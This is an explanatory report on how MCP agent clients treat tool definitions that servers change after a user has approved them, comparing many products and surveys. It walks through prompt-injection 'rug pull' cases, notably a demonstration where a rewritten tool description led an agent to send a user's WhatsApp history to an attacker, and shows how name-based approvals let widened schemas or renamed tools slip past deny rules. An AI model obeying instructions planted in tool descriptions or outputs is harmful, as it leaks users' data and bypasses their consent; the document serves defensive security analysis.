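# How agent clients respond when previously approved tool definitions change

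## What a user approves, and what a server can change afterwards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools offered by separate programs. A tool is a function that a language model can invoke, for example to look up the weather, query a database, send a message or run a command on the user's computer. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may be a package on the user's machine or a service that a company runs elsewhere. The client is the application that connects a model to servers, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor.

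Clients commonly ask the user for permission before a model uses a tool. The server supplies the tool description that both the user and the model see, and it can change that description even after the user has approved the tool. Clients differ in how they respond to such a change.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) calls the application the "host" and uses "client" for each of the connectors that run inside it. Most people who write about MCP call the whole application the client, and the word has that meaning from here on.

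### How a definition reaches the model

A client sends a server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tool definitions. The standard example, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a tool named `get_weather` with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and an input schema. An input schema is a machine-readable specification of the arguments a tool accepts. This tool accepts one, `location`, which must be text. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations.

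Annotations are hints about how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the main ones: whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. Since the server writes its own annotations, the specification requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they don't trust.

The client then puts the definitions into the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. The model chooses a tool by its description and fills in arguments that fit the schema. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and those arguments.

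A tool's description works as an instruction to the model, and it takes effect before anyone calls the tool. The security firm Trail of Bits tested this in April 2025. In the firm's *Jumping the line*, a description told the model to alter every shell command it wrote, and the tested applications, including Claude Desktop, followed this instruction while using other tools. The schema defines what the model can send to the tool. If either the description or the schema changes, the model may act differently even though the user has typed nothing new and the model is the same.

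A `tools/call` message identifies the tool by name, with no version number or reference to the definition the user saw. A call the model makes under last month's description can therefore look identical to one it makes under today's, and a client has to keep its own record to tell them apart.

The server can also change the code behind a tool and leave the definition alone. No comparison of definitions will reveal that.

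### Three things called approval

People use "approval" for three different acts, and a changed definition affects each of them differently.

Connecting a server is the broadest approval a user gives. The user adds the server to a configuration file or clicks through an installation screen. Some clients ask for explicit consent at this point, according to Invariant Labs' security advisory, *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Any description the user reads then covers the tools as they are that day, but the server can list different tools later over the same connection.

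Allowing a single call is much narrower, because the client shows a dialog before the call runs and the approval covers only that call. The user can review each call, but the dialog mostly shows the tool's name and arguments, and sometimes not all of those. When Invariant Labs tested Cursor in April 2025, its confirmation dialog hid part of the tool's input even in the expanded view. Users also typically saw a simplified description while the model received the full one. Someone who clicks "allow" on a familiar tool name may therefore be unable to tell that its description has changed.

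A stored approval is a permission that the client remembers, such as "always allow", so that it can run later calls without asking the user. This is convenient when an agent calls the same tool many times. The simplest approach is to attach the permission to the tool's name, but then the server can rewrite everything else in the definition and the permission still applies. A changed definition does the most damage in this case, because the user sees no dialog where they might catch the change.

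### What the specification asks for

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, allows a server's tool list to change over time. It recommends that a server which has declared support for change notifications send one, `tools/list_changed`, to subscribed clients. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Its tools page does not require a client to compare a new definition with the old one or to ask for approval again.

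The notification signals that the tool list has changed but doesn't name the tool or describe the difference, so the client has to send `tools/list` again to work out what changed. The client also has to opt in, because Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) says a server must not send a type of notification that the client has not requested. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) presents this opt-in stream as new in the July version, along with a second way to get fresh definitions. Each tool list now comes with a lifetime in milliseconds, a hint about how long a client can reuse its copy. The lifetime in the weather example is five minutes.

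These mechanisms help honest servers keep clients up to date. They were not built to stop a hostile server, which can omit the notification and at worst be ignoring a recommendation. A client can also be up to date without the user having consented to the changes.

### A real change: Desktop Commander

Desktop Commander is a server that lets a model run terminal commands and work with files on the user's computer. Its main tool in early 2025 was `execute_command`. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), a study of how tool schemas change between releases, uses Desktop Commander's update from version 0.1.34 to 0.1.35 as its opening example.

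The input schema before the update, which the tool directory page Glama's *execute_command* preserves, was this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": { "type": "string" },
    "timeout_ms": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["command"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line closes the object: the schema rejects any argument it does not list. Version 0.1.35 added one property:

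```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": { "type": "string" },
    "timeout_ms": { "type": "number" },
    "shell": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["command"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Because `shell` is optional, every call that was valid before the update is still valid after it. Software engineers usually judge a change by whether it is backward compatible, and by that standard nobody needs to be told about this one.

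The model can now choose the shell, the program that interprets a command, and this matters to anyone who had already approved the tool. Suppose a user had set the client to always allow `execute_command`, with a filter on the command text, written for bash, to block dangerous commands. The user would have had no reason to block `Remove-Item`, which means nothing in bash but deletes files in PowerShell. The filter is unchanged and still runs on every call, but it no longer limits the tool to commands the user meant to allow. The schema also doesn't restrict `shell` to a list of known shells; it accepts any string.

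Ameur and colleagues call an argument "authority-bearing" if its value can redirect an action to a new target, send data somewhere, change whose account the tool acts for, or change how something executes. A `limit` on the number of search results does none of these. This distinction gives a better test of an update than compatibility, which concerns whether old calls still work. A person who has delegated something to an agent needs to know whether the agent can now do more. A schema widening is a change that lets a tool accept arguments or values it did not accept before. Widenings made up 412 of the 580 compatible schema changes in the study's sample of servers, though many concerned arguments of little consequence.

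The release notes for the Desktop Commander update, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, openly announced shell selection as a feature, gave sample calls with and without the new argument, and pointed out that Windows users could now switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. The release also tightened some controls, for instance by blocking potentially dangerous commands by default. It removed several tools for allowing and blocking commands and paths, and moved those settings into a general configuration that the model can edit through a tool call. A careful user might have welcomed all these changes, or might have wanted to reconsider an "always allow" granted a week earlier.

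That user may never have had reason to think about it. People who had installed the server through npx, a command that downloads and runs packages, did not need to do anything to update, according to Desktop Commander's *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.37*. Whether they were asked about the new version depended on the client.

### A hostile change: the rug pull

A malicious server can use the same route to make a tool harmful after the user has approved it, which is called a "rug pull". Invariant Labs described the problem on 1 April 2025 and compared it to a known weakness of package indexes, where an attacker can upload a package and later add harmful code. Six days later, the company published a working demonstration.

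In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent running in Cursor was connected to two servers. One was a genuine server that gave it access to the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker controlled the other, which offered a single tool that returned a random fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user installed and approved it. On its second launch, the server sent a different description, with hidden instructions for using the WhatsApp tools. The agent then sent the user's chat history to a phone number chosen by the attacker.

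The model did not need to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because the new description could influence it just by being in the context. A user who watched only for calls to the suspicious server would therefore have seen none. Isolating that server from the rest of the machine would not have helped either, because the attack consisted entirely of text. Cursor did ask for confirmation before sending the WhatsApp message, but the dialog concerned a trusted tool and looked ordinary at a glance. Invariant Labs also noted that an attacker could change the description only briefly, or only for selected users, which would make the change hard to trace.

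Researchers staged this attack against the clients of spring 2025, so it doesn't show how often real servers turn hostile. But the approval screen offered no protection against it, because the user had correctly approved a harmless tool and the client treated that approval as final. Invariant Labs found that some clients showed users a tool's description at the start but did not notify them when it changed.

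Two days after the demonstration, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that clients should show users the initial tool descriptions and alert them if those descriptions ever change. Willison was pessimistic about prompt injection in general (text that smuggles instructions to a model) and admitted to having no convincing remedy for it, but rug pulls seemed more tractable. Willison also suggested treating the specification's SHOULDs about human oversight as MUSTs.

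Trail of Bits recommended alerting users or administrators whenever a new tool appears or an existing description changes. Invariant Labs advised clients to pin tools by storing a hash, a short digest of the description, and checking it before using the tool. A failed check can block the tool until someone reviews it, whereas an alert leaves the decision to a person who may be busy.

All three recommendations focus on descriptions, which is understandable given the attacks that prompted them. But a client that compared only descriptions could still miss a new argument like `shell`, so it would have to compare the schema too.

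### What to ask of a client

A client might fetch the tool list once at start-up, again after each change notification, or whenever its cached copy expires. Until it re-reads the list, it may keep using a stale definition, one that the server has since replaced. That can break calls, but it also temporarily keeps a hostile new description away from the model. The delay offers little protection by itself. Invariant Labs' server did not send its hostile description until its second launch, when a client that reads the list only at start-up would read it again.

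A silent reload occurs when a client starts using a changed tool definition without informing the user. Clients that do give notice may show a visible message, write a line to a log file, or emit an event that a developer's code may or may not handle. These are not equally useful to the person whose messages are at risk.

When a tool's definition changes, a client can keep honouring the stored approval because the tool's name still matches, or it can suspend the approval and ask the user again, which is re-approval. A client could also display a notice about the update and let the tool run anyway. If the client keeps the old approval for the Desktop Commander user with "always allow" switched on, the first command in a shell chosen by the model runs before anyone has agreed to it.

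## When desktop assistants and coding tools re-read the tool list

A client can't tell the user about a changed definition until it has fetched the new version. It can fetch the tool list at start-up, after a change notification, when its cache expires, when it reconnects, or when the user clicks a refresh button. Products differ in which of these they act on. Several changed their behaviour during 2026, so a complaint that a client ignores updates is of little use without a version number.

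Fetching a tool definition and sending it to the model are separate steps. OpenAI explains that its coding agent, Codex, sends the model definitions of both its own tools and those from MCP servers in a `tools` field. This list gets long when many servers are connected, and coding agents now withhold part of it. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, began doing this by default in version 2.1.7, on 14 January 2026. If the descriptions of MCP tools would fill more than 10% of the context window, the model has to find the tools through a search tool. Codex made tool search the default for MCP tools in version 0.143.0, on 8 July, according to *MCP fixes and known issues in Codex* (2026), a list kept by MintMCP, which sells MCP software.

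Vaughan (2026), who runs a blog about Codex, writes that Codex first gives the model the names and descriptions of deferred tools, and provides a tool's full schema only when the model searches for that tool. A rewritten description can therefore influence the model immediately, but the model doesn't see a new argument, such as Desktop Commander's `shell`, until it looks up the tool. In Claude Code, by contrast, when a server finishes connecting during a task, the model's next request lists only the names of that server's tools.

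### Starting up with an old list

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ordinarily sends `tools/list` after each connection and retries up to three times after a temporary network or server error. Users tend to restart a client to fix a stale tool definition, and this works with clients that request the list each time they connect.

Two coding agents have since started keeping tool lists between sessions. Claude Code 2.1.221 introduced a "discovery cache" for remote servers. At start-up, it loads the list saved in a previous session and does not contact the server until the model calls one of the server's tools. The tools are available to the model as soon as the user sends a first message, but the model may write its first call using a definition the server has already replaced. The cache was on by default until version 2.1.238. It is now off unless the user turns it on or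 Anthropic's gradual rollout has reached the account.

Claude Code's `/mcp` panel can show the age of the tool list, with a status such as "cached 2h ago · connects on first use · 5 tools". The user can tell from this that the list may be out of date, but not whether it differs from the server's current list.

Codex began reusing tool catalogues across sessions in version 0.145.0, released on 21 July 2026, which also let servers opt out. MintMCP advises opting out if a server's tools change while it runs, because otherwise the next session can start with a stale catalogue. The motive for caching is faster startup, according to the title of an earlier Codex change, *Store apps tool cache in disk to reduce startup time*.

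Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI v0.151.0* that teams with many servers were waiting 10 to 30 seconds for Codex to start. Version 0.151.0 waits only for servers the user has marked as required. It contacts the others in the background and adds their tools as they respond, so the tool list now grows during a conversation even when no server has changed anything.

Expiry could limit how old a cached list gets. Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires a lifetime for the list, and a client that re-read the list whenever that lifetime ran out would catch changes the server never announced. Anthropic instead describes Claude Code as picking up changes through notifications and reconnections. The code for Codex's apps refers to a lifetime for its connector cache, which suggests that at least this cache expires.

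### Claude Code and the change notification

*tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature*, a blog post by the developer Seuros, gives the fullest account of a client ignoring a change notification. It describes using Claude Code with a code-checking server called Dictator. In a project it has not yet set up, Dictator offers one tool, `occupy`. When the model called it, Dictator made its working tools available and sent the notification, but Claude Code did not fetch the new list. When the model found the tools missing, it ran Dictator from the command line instead. The tools appeared only after Seuros reconnected the server with the `/mcp` command.

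This complaint applies to versions before 2.1.0. Anthropic's changelog lists support for the notification in that version, dated 7 January 2026, and Seuros confirmed in a February update that the problem was gone.

A later thread on Cursor's user forum, titled *MCP*, makes this less clear. It describes the same fault in both Cursor's command-line tool and Claude Code, citing issue 62058 in Claude Code's repository. The thread doesn't give a version for either product. But GitHub numbers issues in order, and Anthropic's release notes for 18 February 2026 cite issues numbered around 26,000, so issue 62058 was almost certainly filed after version 2.1.0 came out.

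The changelog and the report can both be right. The reporter may have been running an old version or hit a case that the January change didn't cover. Tool search could also explain the report, since a new tool can be in the client's list but not in the model's context. To a user, this looks much like a client that never fetched the tool.

At least one gap of this kind came from prompt caching, in which model providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it for the next request. In version 2.1.30, released on 3 February, Anthropic fixed a fault in which Claude Code's prompt cache detected changes to tool names but not to descriptions or input schemas, the kind of change a rug pull makes. For the first four weeks of notification support, Claude Code may therefore have fetched a rewritten definition while the model kept using the old one.

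In current versions, Claude Code fetches the updated tool list when a notification arrives, both in interactive sessions and when a script runs Claude Code. If the fetch fails, it keeps the previous tools until a later fetch succeeds. In describing these updates, Anthropic doesn't mention any message telling the user what changed.

The notification can also fail to arrive. With servers that use the July 2026 revision of MCP, Claude Code receives notifications over a connection that it holds open. If that connection closes within ten seconds, Claude Code reopens it up to three times, then stops trying until it next connects to the server. If the connection lasts longer before closing, as is common with serverless hosting, Claude Code reopens it up to five times in an hour, then waits about six hours before trying again. In the meantime, it uses the last list it fetched, unless the user reconnects.

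### Cursor, Codex, Zed and others

In a test from the *MCP* thread, a server starts with one tool, `trigger_refresh`. When the model calls it, the server adds a second tool, `hello_world`, and sends the notification. In Cursor's command-line tool, `hello_world` stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. An earlier forum report, *MCP client update tools*, describes the same behaviour in Cursor. The workaround reported there was to update the timestamp on Cursor's MCP configuration file, which made Cursor request the tool list. Cursor's team has acknowledged the limitation but hasn't given a date for a fix.

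The *MCP* thread and Seuros both treat a client's failure to refresh its tool list as a breach of the specification. Such a client is unhelpful, but it is hard to point to a rule it breaks. Seuros claims that clients "SHOULD" refresh the list, but the sentence quoted in the post applies that word to the server, which should send the notification. The client's side of the exchange appears in a diagram. One participant in the forum thread calls Cursor's behaviour a conformance gap but admits finding no explicit requirement for clients to fetch the list again.

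Seuros also wrote the missing feature for Codex and submitted it as pull request 12449. OpenAI closed the pull request because the company accepts outside code by invitation only. The maintainer added that the team sets priorities by user votes, and the linked issue had none. That was the position in February 2026. In August, a diagram in *MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaughan, 2026) showed Codex subscribing to change notifications under the new revision. The diagram illustrates the protocol and ends when the notification arrives, so it doesn't establish that Codex then fetches anything.

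Zed, a code editor, is the best-documented case because the code change is public. Sørnes and Zubiaga explain in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification* that Zed used to load tools once, when a server started. If the server later modified or removed a tool, Zed kept the old version until the user restarted the server. Their change, pull request 42453, makes Zed listen for the notification and reload that server's whole tool list. Zed logs the server's name when a notification arrives, but not which tool changed, and few users will read the log, so in the terms used here Zed went from stale definitions to silent reloads.

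Two other coding agents made the same change. Seuros reports that opencode merged a fix. Charm's Crush also needed a change, which Lin and Becker contributed in *feat(mcp): notifications support*, although Seuros says Crush "always worked".

Early on, Claude Desktop did not support the notification that a server's tool list had changed. In the GitHub discussion *Using notifications/tools/list_changed*, a developer had modified the example weather server to add a tool and send this notification, but saw no sign that Claude Desktop then fetched the list. Someone replied that the developer had used the notification correctly but Claude Desktop didn't support it.

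### Refreshing by hand

Claude users can manually refresh the tool list of a remote MCP server they have connected as a "connector". *Refreshing Your Claude Connector to Get New Tools*, by Ryo, gives the steps for the connector offered by the company Wheelhouse. The user opens Connectors in Claude's settings, finds Wheelhouse, and selects "Refresh tools list" from the three-dot menu. Claude then loads any tools that Wheelhouse has added or changed since the user first connected.

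Wheelhouse needs its customers to do this because it sometimes renames tools, which can break workflows that depend on the old names. Ryo writes that the company can usually refresh the list from its own side, but not always. The button is therefore partly a fallback.

After the refresh, the user can see every tool, sorted by whether it only reads data or can also write and delete, and can set each one to run automatically, ask first, or stay off. This would be a good moment to review what changed, but the instructions describe no comparison with the old list. They present the refresh as a way to get new features and keep existing work running. (Whether a permission set earlier still covers a rewritten tool is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

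A fault in July 2026 gave people another reason to click the refresh button without thinking about it. MintMCP's *MCP client fixes and known issues* (2026) describes connectors on Claude's website and in Claude Desktop losing tools, or the total across all connectors dropping to exactly 256. Refreshing restored the full set, but only for minutes to hours, and with two connectors, refreshing one could push out the other's tools. Affected users might therefore refresh several times a day.

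In Claude Code, the user can reconnect a server from the `/mcp` panel. This discards the cached tool list if the server is already connected, but if Claude Code has only loaded the server from its discovery cache, reconnecting opens the connection and keeps the cached list. Disabling the server or clearing its authentication discards the cached list, and Claude Code then fetches the list from the server at the next connection.

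Version 2.1.211 added another option, which re-reads connected servers' lists without reconnecting, for cases such as a missed notification, according to the unofficial release notes in Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026). A setting controls whether the option is available. Its output gives the number of tools on each server and lists those added or removed. A tool that keeps its name but gets a new description is neither added nor removed, so a rug pull of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated could be missing from both lists.

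### Reasons for delay

Prompt caching is the best technical argument for not applying every change immediately. The cache works on the beginning of the prompt, so a difference near the start forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. In *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic*, Park (August 2025) showed that Codex stored its MCP servers in a structure with no fixed order. The same tools could come out in a different order on each turn, which was enough to break caching in long sessions. Park fixed this by sorting the tools by name.

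A rewritten description would have the same effect, and the cost rises with the length of the conversation. Codex avoids part of this cost by appending the schemas the model has searched for to the end of the context, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. The July specification also recommends that servers return tools in a fixed order, partly to improve cache hits. When a user reloads plugins, which may bundle MCP servers, Claude Code can warn that the next message would make the model re-read the conversation.

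This shows that a mid-session update can be expensive, but not that any vendor ignored notifications for that reason. OpenAI closed Seuros' pull request over its contribution policy, and Anthropic added the feature. A participant in the Cursor thread raises a different concern, that a server that often changes its list could trigger too many requests. The suggested solution is to act on the first notification and combine any that follow shortly after, which delays an update by moments rather than a whole session.

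The documented reasons for caching the tool list are cost and speed. Any protection from hostile descriptions is incidental, and the delay in re-reading the list can also help an attacker. Invariant Labs warned that an attacker's server might send a malicious description once and then restore the harmless one. A client with a cache could keep the malicious version, and might carry it into the next session, while a client that re-reads the list would soon drop it.

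### The server operators' complaint

People who run honest servers see stale tool definitions as a defect. MCProspero's *RFC 001*, written by the operators of an MCP platform, describes deploying new tools, new parameters or better instructions while users' clients keep using the definitions they cached when they connected. Calls then break, or users miss new features without knowing it. Its statement that Claude Code has no handler for the notification is out of date for version 2.1.0 and later.

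The problem is worst for remote servers. A local server's definitions usually come from the same package as its code, so both change together when the client next launches it. But a company can update a remote service in the middle of a user's session, leaving the model to call the new code using an outdated description.

Some useful designs depend on clients updating the tool list promptly. A server might show only a login tool until the user signs in, or detect the type of project and offer the tools that suit it. This keeps the list short and saves context. Seuros also makes a safety argument, since Dictator offers its more destructive tools only after confirming that the project is under version control. If clients ignore the notification that the list has changed, operators have to offer every tool at start-up, including those the user may never need.

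MCProspero bypasses the client. Its server detects when a client has old definitions and puts instructions for the model in the results of ordinary tool calls. If an update breaks old calls, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. If it adds features, the model mentions them at a convenient point. If only the behavioural guidance has changed, the model adopts it without the user's knowledge.

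This workaround is sensible for an honest operator, but it relies on the model following instructions in a tool's output, and a malicious server could do the same. A client therefore gains less by keeping old definitions, because once the model calls a tool, the server can send it new instructions even if the client never re-reads the list.

A client that ignores notifications therefore serves its user poorly. It keeps stale definitions for the session, then loads the new ones at the next connection, usually without telling the user or offering a chance to review them. The table lists what each product does, with "not described" where the evidence doesn't cover whether the user is notified.

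| Product | Version or date | What makes it re-read the list | Notice of a changed definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before 2.1.0 | New connection, including a manual one through `/mcp` | Not described | Seuros' test |
| Claude Code | 2.1.0 (7 January 2026) onwards | Change notification or new connection | Not described | Anthropic's changelog and Anthropic's documentation; disputed, without a version, in the *MCP* thread |
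| Claude Code with discovery cache | 2.1.221 onwards; off by default since 2.1.238 | Starts from a saved list; discarding the entry forces a fresh fetch at the next connection | Age of the saved list, in `/mcp` | Anthropic's documentation |
| Claude Code, on-demand refresh | 2.1.211 (15 July 2026), behind a setting | Request to re-read connected servers | Tools added or removed | Tech Dev Notes, unofficial |
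| Claude connectors | 2026 | "Refresh tools list", or a remote refresh by the operator | Current tools and permission levels; no comparison described | Ryo's instructions |
| Claude Desktop | Early versions | Not the change notification | Not described | *Using notifications/tools/list_changed* |
| Cursor command-line tool | 2026, version not given | Session restart | Not described | Test in the *MCP* thread |
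| Cursor | Earlier report | Touching the configuration file | Not described | *MCP client update tools* |
| Codex | February 2026 | Not the change notification | Not described | Seuros' closed pull request |
| Codex | 0.145.0 (21 July 2026) onwards | Reuses the saved catalogue across sessions unless the server opts out | Not described | MintMCP's release list |
| Zed | Before pull request 42453 | Server start | Not described | Sørnes and Zubiaga |
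| Zed | After pull request 42453 | Server start or change notification | Log line naming the server | Sørnes and Zubiaga's code |
| Crush | After change 967 | Change notification | Not described | Lin and Becker; Seuros |
| opencode | After pull request 5913 | Change notification | Not described | Seuros |

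## Whether an old approval still covers a changed tool

Before running a tool, a client checks whether the user has already approved it. Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and several other clients look up the approval by the tool's name, usually combined with the server's name, without checking the description or input schema. An approval therefore still applies after any change that keeps the name, but a renamed tool is treated as new.

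### One "always allow" and three changes

Anthropic documents the format for Claude Code. A rule for an MCP tool consists of `mcp`, the server's name and the tool's name, joined by double underscores. Someone who had connected Desktop Commander as `desktop-commander` and wanted `execute_command` to run without a dialog would have this in a settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__desktop-commander__execute_command"]
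  }
}
```

If the server then rewrites the tool's description, Claude Code fetches the new tool list, and the model may start calling the tool at different times or with different commands. The tool's name is still `execute_command`, so the rule matches each call and the command runs without a dialog.

Next, the server adds the `shell` argument, as the real server did in version 0.1.35. The rule still matches, and the user can't limit it to the old arguments. Rules for built-in tools can have a restriction in parentheses, but Claude Code skips any MCP rule with parentheses when it loads a settings file. The command-line option `--disallowedTools` does accept a deny rule for a single parameter of an MCP tool. The user could use it to block every call that sets `shell`, but only if they already know the argument exists.

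Finally, the server renames the tool `run_command` and changes nothing else. The rule no longer matches, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks the user for approval. The rename is the only one of the three changes that triggers this prompt, though it matters least to the user's safety. Honest operators also rename tools, as Wheelhouse does with its Claude connector.

A rename does more harm when the rule forbids something. Suppose a user allows every tool from a GitHub server with `mcp__github__*` and denies `mcp__github__delete_file`. If the server renames that tool `remove_file`, the deny rule no longer matches it but the wildcard does, so the model can delete files without an approval prompt. Claude Code warns at start-up about deny rules that match no known tool, to catch typos, but it exempts names that contain an underscore, as all MCP rules do.

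The old allow rule also stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. If a later release uses the name `execute_command` for an entirely different tool, the rule covers that tool as well. If a user instead starts getting the same server through a plugin, the plugin's name becomes part of the tool's full name. The old rule then doesn't match, and Claude Code asks for approval again even though the tool's definition hasn't changed.

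### How other clients record an approval

Cursor's *permissions.json reference* gives entries of the form `server:tool`, where `server` is the name in the user's own configuration file. Command-line rules in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, look like `MyMCP(create_issue)`, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. The coding tool Cline has an `autoApprove` setting, which PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP policy software, describes as a list of tool names. GitLab has a similar list for each server, called `approvedTools`.

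VS Code shows saved approvals as checkboxes. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a list grouped by server, where the user can approve one tool or all of a server's tools. One permission lets a tool run without a dialog, and a second lets its output enter the conversation without review. The second is worth keeping off for a server the user doesn't fully trust, since tool output can also contain instructions.

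Claude's connectors have three permission levels, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can apply them to single tools or to whole categories, such as read-only tools. Anthropic's guide doesn't explain how a tool gets its category, or which setting applies if an update moves it to another category. If the categories follow the server's own annotations, a server could move a tool into a category set to "Always allow" by relabelling it.

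These guides from Cursor, GitHub and Microsoft, and Anthropic's guide to connectors, explain in detail how to grant and revoke an approval, but none of them describes what happens to that approval when the tool's definition changes.

Several formats also let users approve more than one tool at once. Cursor's `github:*` covers every tool a server offers, and so does `approvedTools: true` in GitLab's configuration. These approvals include tools the server adds later, which then run without a prompt. Narrower patterns depend on the names the server chooses. A user might write `get_*` in Claude Code or `list_*` in Cursor to cover tools that only read data, but a server can give such a name to a tool that deletes files. Cursor warns that its allowlists are a convenience and not a security boundary.

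The person who approved a tool may not be the person using it when it changes. Cursor reads permissions files from both the project folder and the user's own folder, and recommends committing the project file so that teammates inherit its rules. An account owner's connector settings apply to the whole organisation, and members can't override them. Hundreds of colleagues may therefore be using a tool whose original definition only one person read.

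An approval that expires can cover only the changes made before it lapses. *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, describes two choices in the approval dialog: "Run", which approves one call, and "Allowlist MCP Tool", which is permanent. The user wanted a third choice that would last for one chat. Copilot CLI users can approve a tool once, for the rest of the session, or for the current repository. By default, GitLab requires manual approval of every MCP tool in each session, so users are asked again about tools that have changed since the last session, but also about those that haven't.

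Users can also withdraw approvals themselves. In VS Code, the command "Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations" clears all of them. In Copilot CLI, `/reset-allowed-tools` clears those given during the session and those saved for the current location. These commands are useful when the user knows a tool has been updated.

### A survey of eight products

Ameur and colleagues examined what deployed software does when an approved tool's schema widens. Their survey, dated 30 September 2026, covers three software development kits (SDKs, the libraries developers use to build clients), four applications, and the scanner mcp-scan.

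They could run four of the eight products, and for these they built a server that changes a tool called `read_file` mid-session. The change keeps the tool's name and description but removes a restriction that confined it to a sandbox and adds an argument, `webhookUrl`, that takes a web address. This severely widens what the tool can do. The server then sends a change notification, and each client fetches the tool list again and calls `read_file` with a value that only the new schema accepts.

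| Product | Version | Evidence | Response to the wider schema | Asks again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | 1.31.0 | Test and source code | Delivers the new list only if the developer has added a handler; makes no comparison; sends the call | No |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Test and source code | Passes on the notification only through a developer's handler; sends the call | No |
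| Vercel AI SDK | `ai` 7.0.123, `@ai-sdk/mcp` 2.0.63 | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports that the tool changed | No |
| VS Code, agent mode | 1.139.1 | Source code | Derives the tool's identifier from its name, so approvals survive | No |
| Claude Code | 2.1.285 | Documentation | Refreshes the list after a notification; permission rules match tool names | No, according to the documentation |
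| Claude Desktop | 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Approval for each tool; documentation doesn't cover changes | Not determinable |
| Cursor | 3.22 | Documentation | Approval by default, with an allowlist by name; documentation doesn't cover changes | Not determinable |
| mcp-scan | 0.4.2 | Test and source code | Compares descriptions only, so gives no warning | No |

None of the six products whose behaviour Ameur and colleagues could determine asks for approval again when a tool's definition changes. They also looked for clients that ask again only when the change would break old calls, and for clients that consider whether the change lets the tool do more, but found neither kind.

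The tests provide less evidence about stored approvals than the total of six suggests, because all four products that the researchers ran are SDKs or scanners. An SDK mostly leaves it to the application to ask the user, and a scanner only issues warnings. The tests therefore show that a wider schema passes through these layers without a check, and that an application built on them must add its own. None of the tests covered a user who had clicked "always allow" before the change.

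The evidence on whether an old approval covers a changed tool comes from VS Code's source code and, less conclusively, Claude Code's documentation. In VS Code, if a tool's identifier comes from its name, a new description or argument doesn't change the identifier, so the saved approval still applies. Claude Code's documentation implies the same, unless the program makes a check that Anthropic hasn't documented. Claude Code is closed source, but anyone can install it, so a test with the `read_file` server and a saved rule could settle this.

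The VS Code result may soon need checking again. Microsoft is replacing the program that runs agent sessions inside the editor. It plans to remove the older "Local harness" in February 2027, and the newer "Copilot harness" offers different approval options. Ameur and colleagues report which version of VS Code they used but not which harness.

Given Cursor's documented format, approvals probably still apply after a tool changes there too, but Cursor has not always behaved as documented. In the forum thread *MCP Allowlist not working*, a user of version 2.2.14 reported that clicking "Add to Allowlist" did not add the tool's name. A reply pointed out that the dialog showed the tool as `get_sheet_data`, while the allowlist recorded it under a longer name that began with the server's. A later report, *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, says that Cursor saves entries and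 keeps them through a restart but never matches them, so Cursor asks for approval before every call. The user had tried both wildcards and an exact entry for one Jira tool, while approvals for shell commands in the same file worked.

A client with this fault asks every time, including after a definition changes. An observer who changed a tool and then saw a dialog might wrongly conclude that the client had detected the change. A sound test would first confirm that the saved approval suppresses the dialog for the unchanged tool.

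### Clients that never asked

Many clients don't ask for approval of tool calls by default, so they have no old approval that could cover a changed tool. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens by default to an ordinary MCP tool call in 41 popular open-source clients and found no approval step in 32 of them. Those 32 are all 16 SDKs in the study and 16 of the 25 applications, among them Cline, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI, n8n and opencode.

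Seven applications ask before ordinary calls: VS Code, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code CLI. Codex uses the tool's annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code has a language model classify the call. Some of the 32 have narrower checks. LobeHub, for instance, asks about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files, but not about an ordinary deletion through a server the user has added.

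In the 32 clients, connecting the server is the only approval the user gives unless they change the settings. A new description or argument then takes effect as if the user had chosen "always allow" for everything. Whether a client asks before calls matters most if it loads changed definitions mid-session, as Zed, Crush and opencode now do. Zed and Crush ask before ordinary calls, so the user has some chance to stop a bad one. opencode runs the next call without showing a dialog.

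Yao and colleagues used AI coding agents to trace each client's source code. They had a second agent from another vendor repeat the work for 20 clients, and it reached the same result every time. They also ran seven clients with a harmless server that kept a list of notes, and told each client to delete a note titled "old draft". Opencode and four SDKs deleted it without asking. In interactive mode, Crush and Codex first showed a dialog, and cancelling it prevented the tool call. These results support what the agents found in the source code about the approval step, though most of the 41 clients were not tested this way.

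A server can ask the user for confirmation itself, but this is rare. Yao and colleagues estimate from a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval, 82% to 95%). Such a confirmation is part of the server's code, so an update can also remove it.

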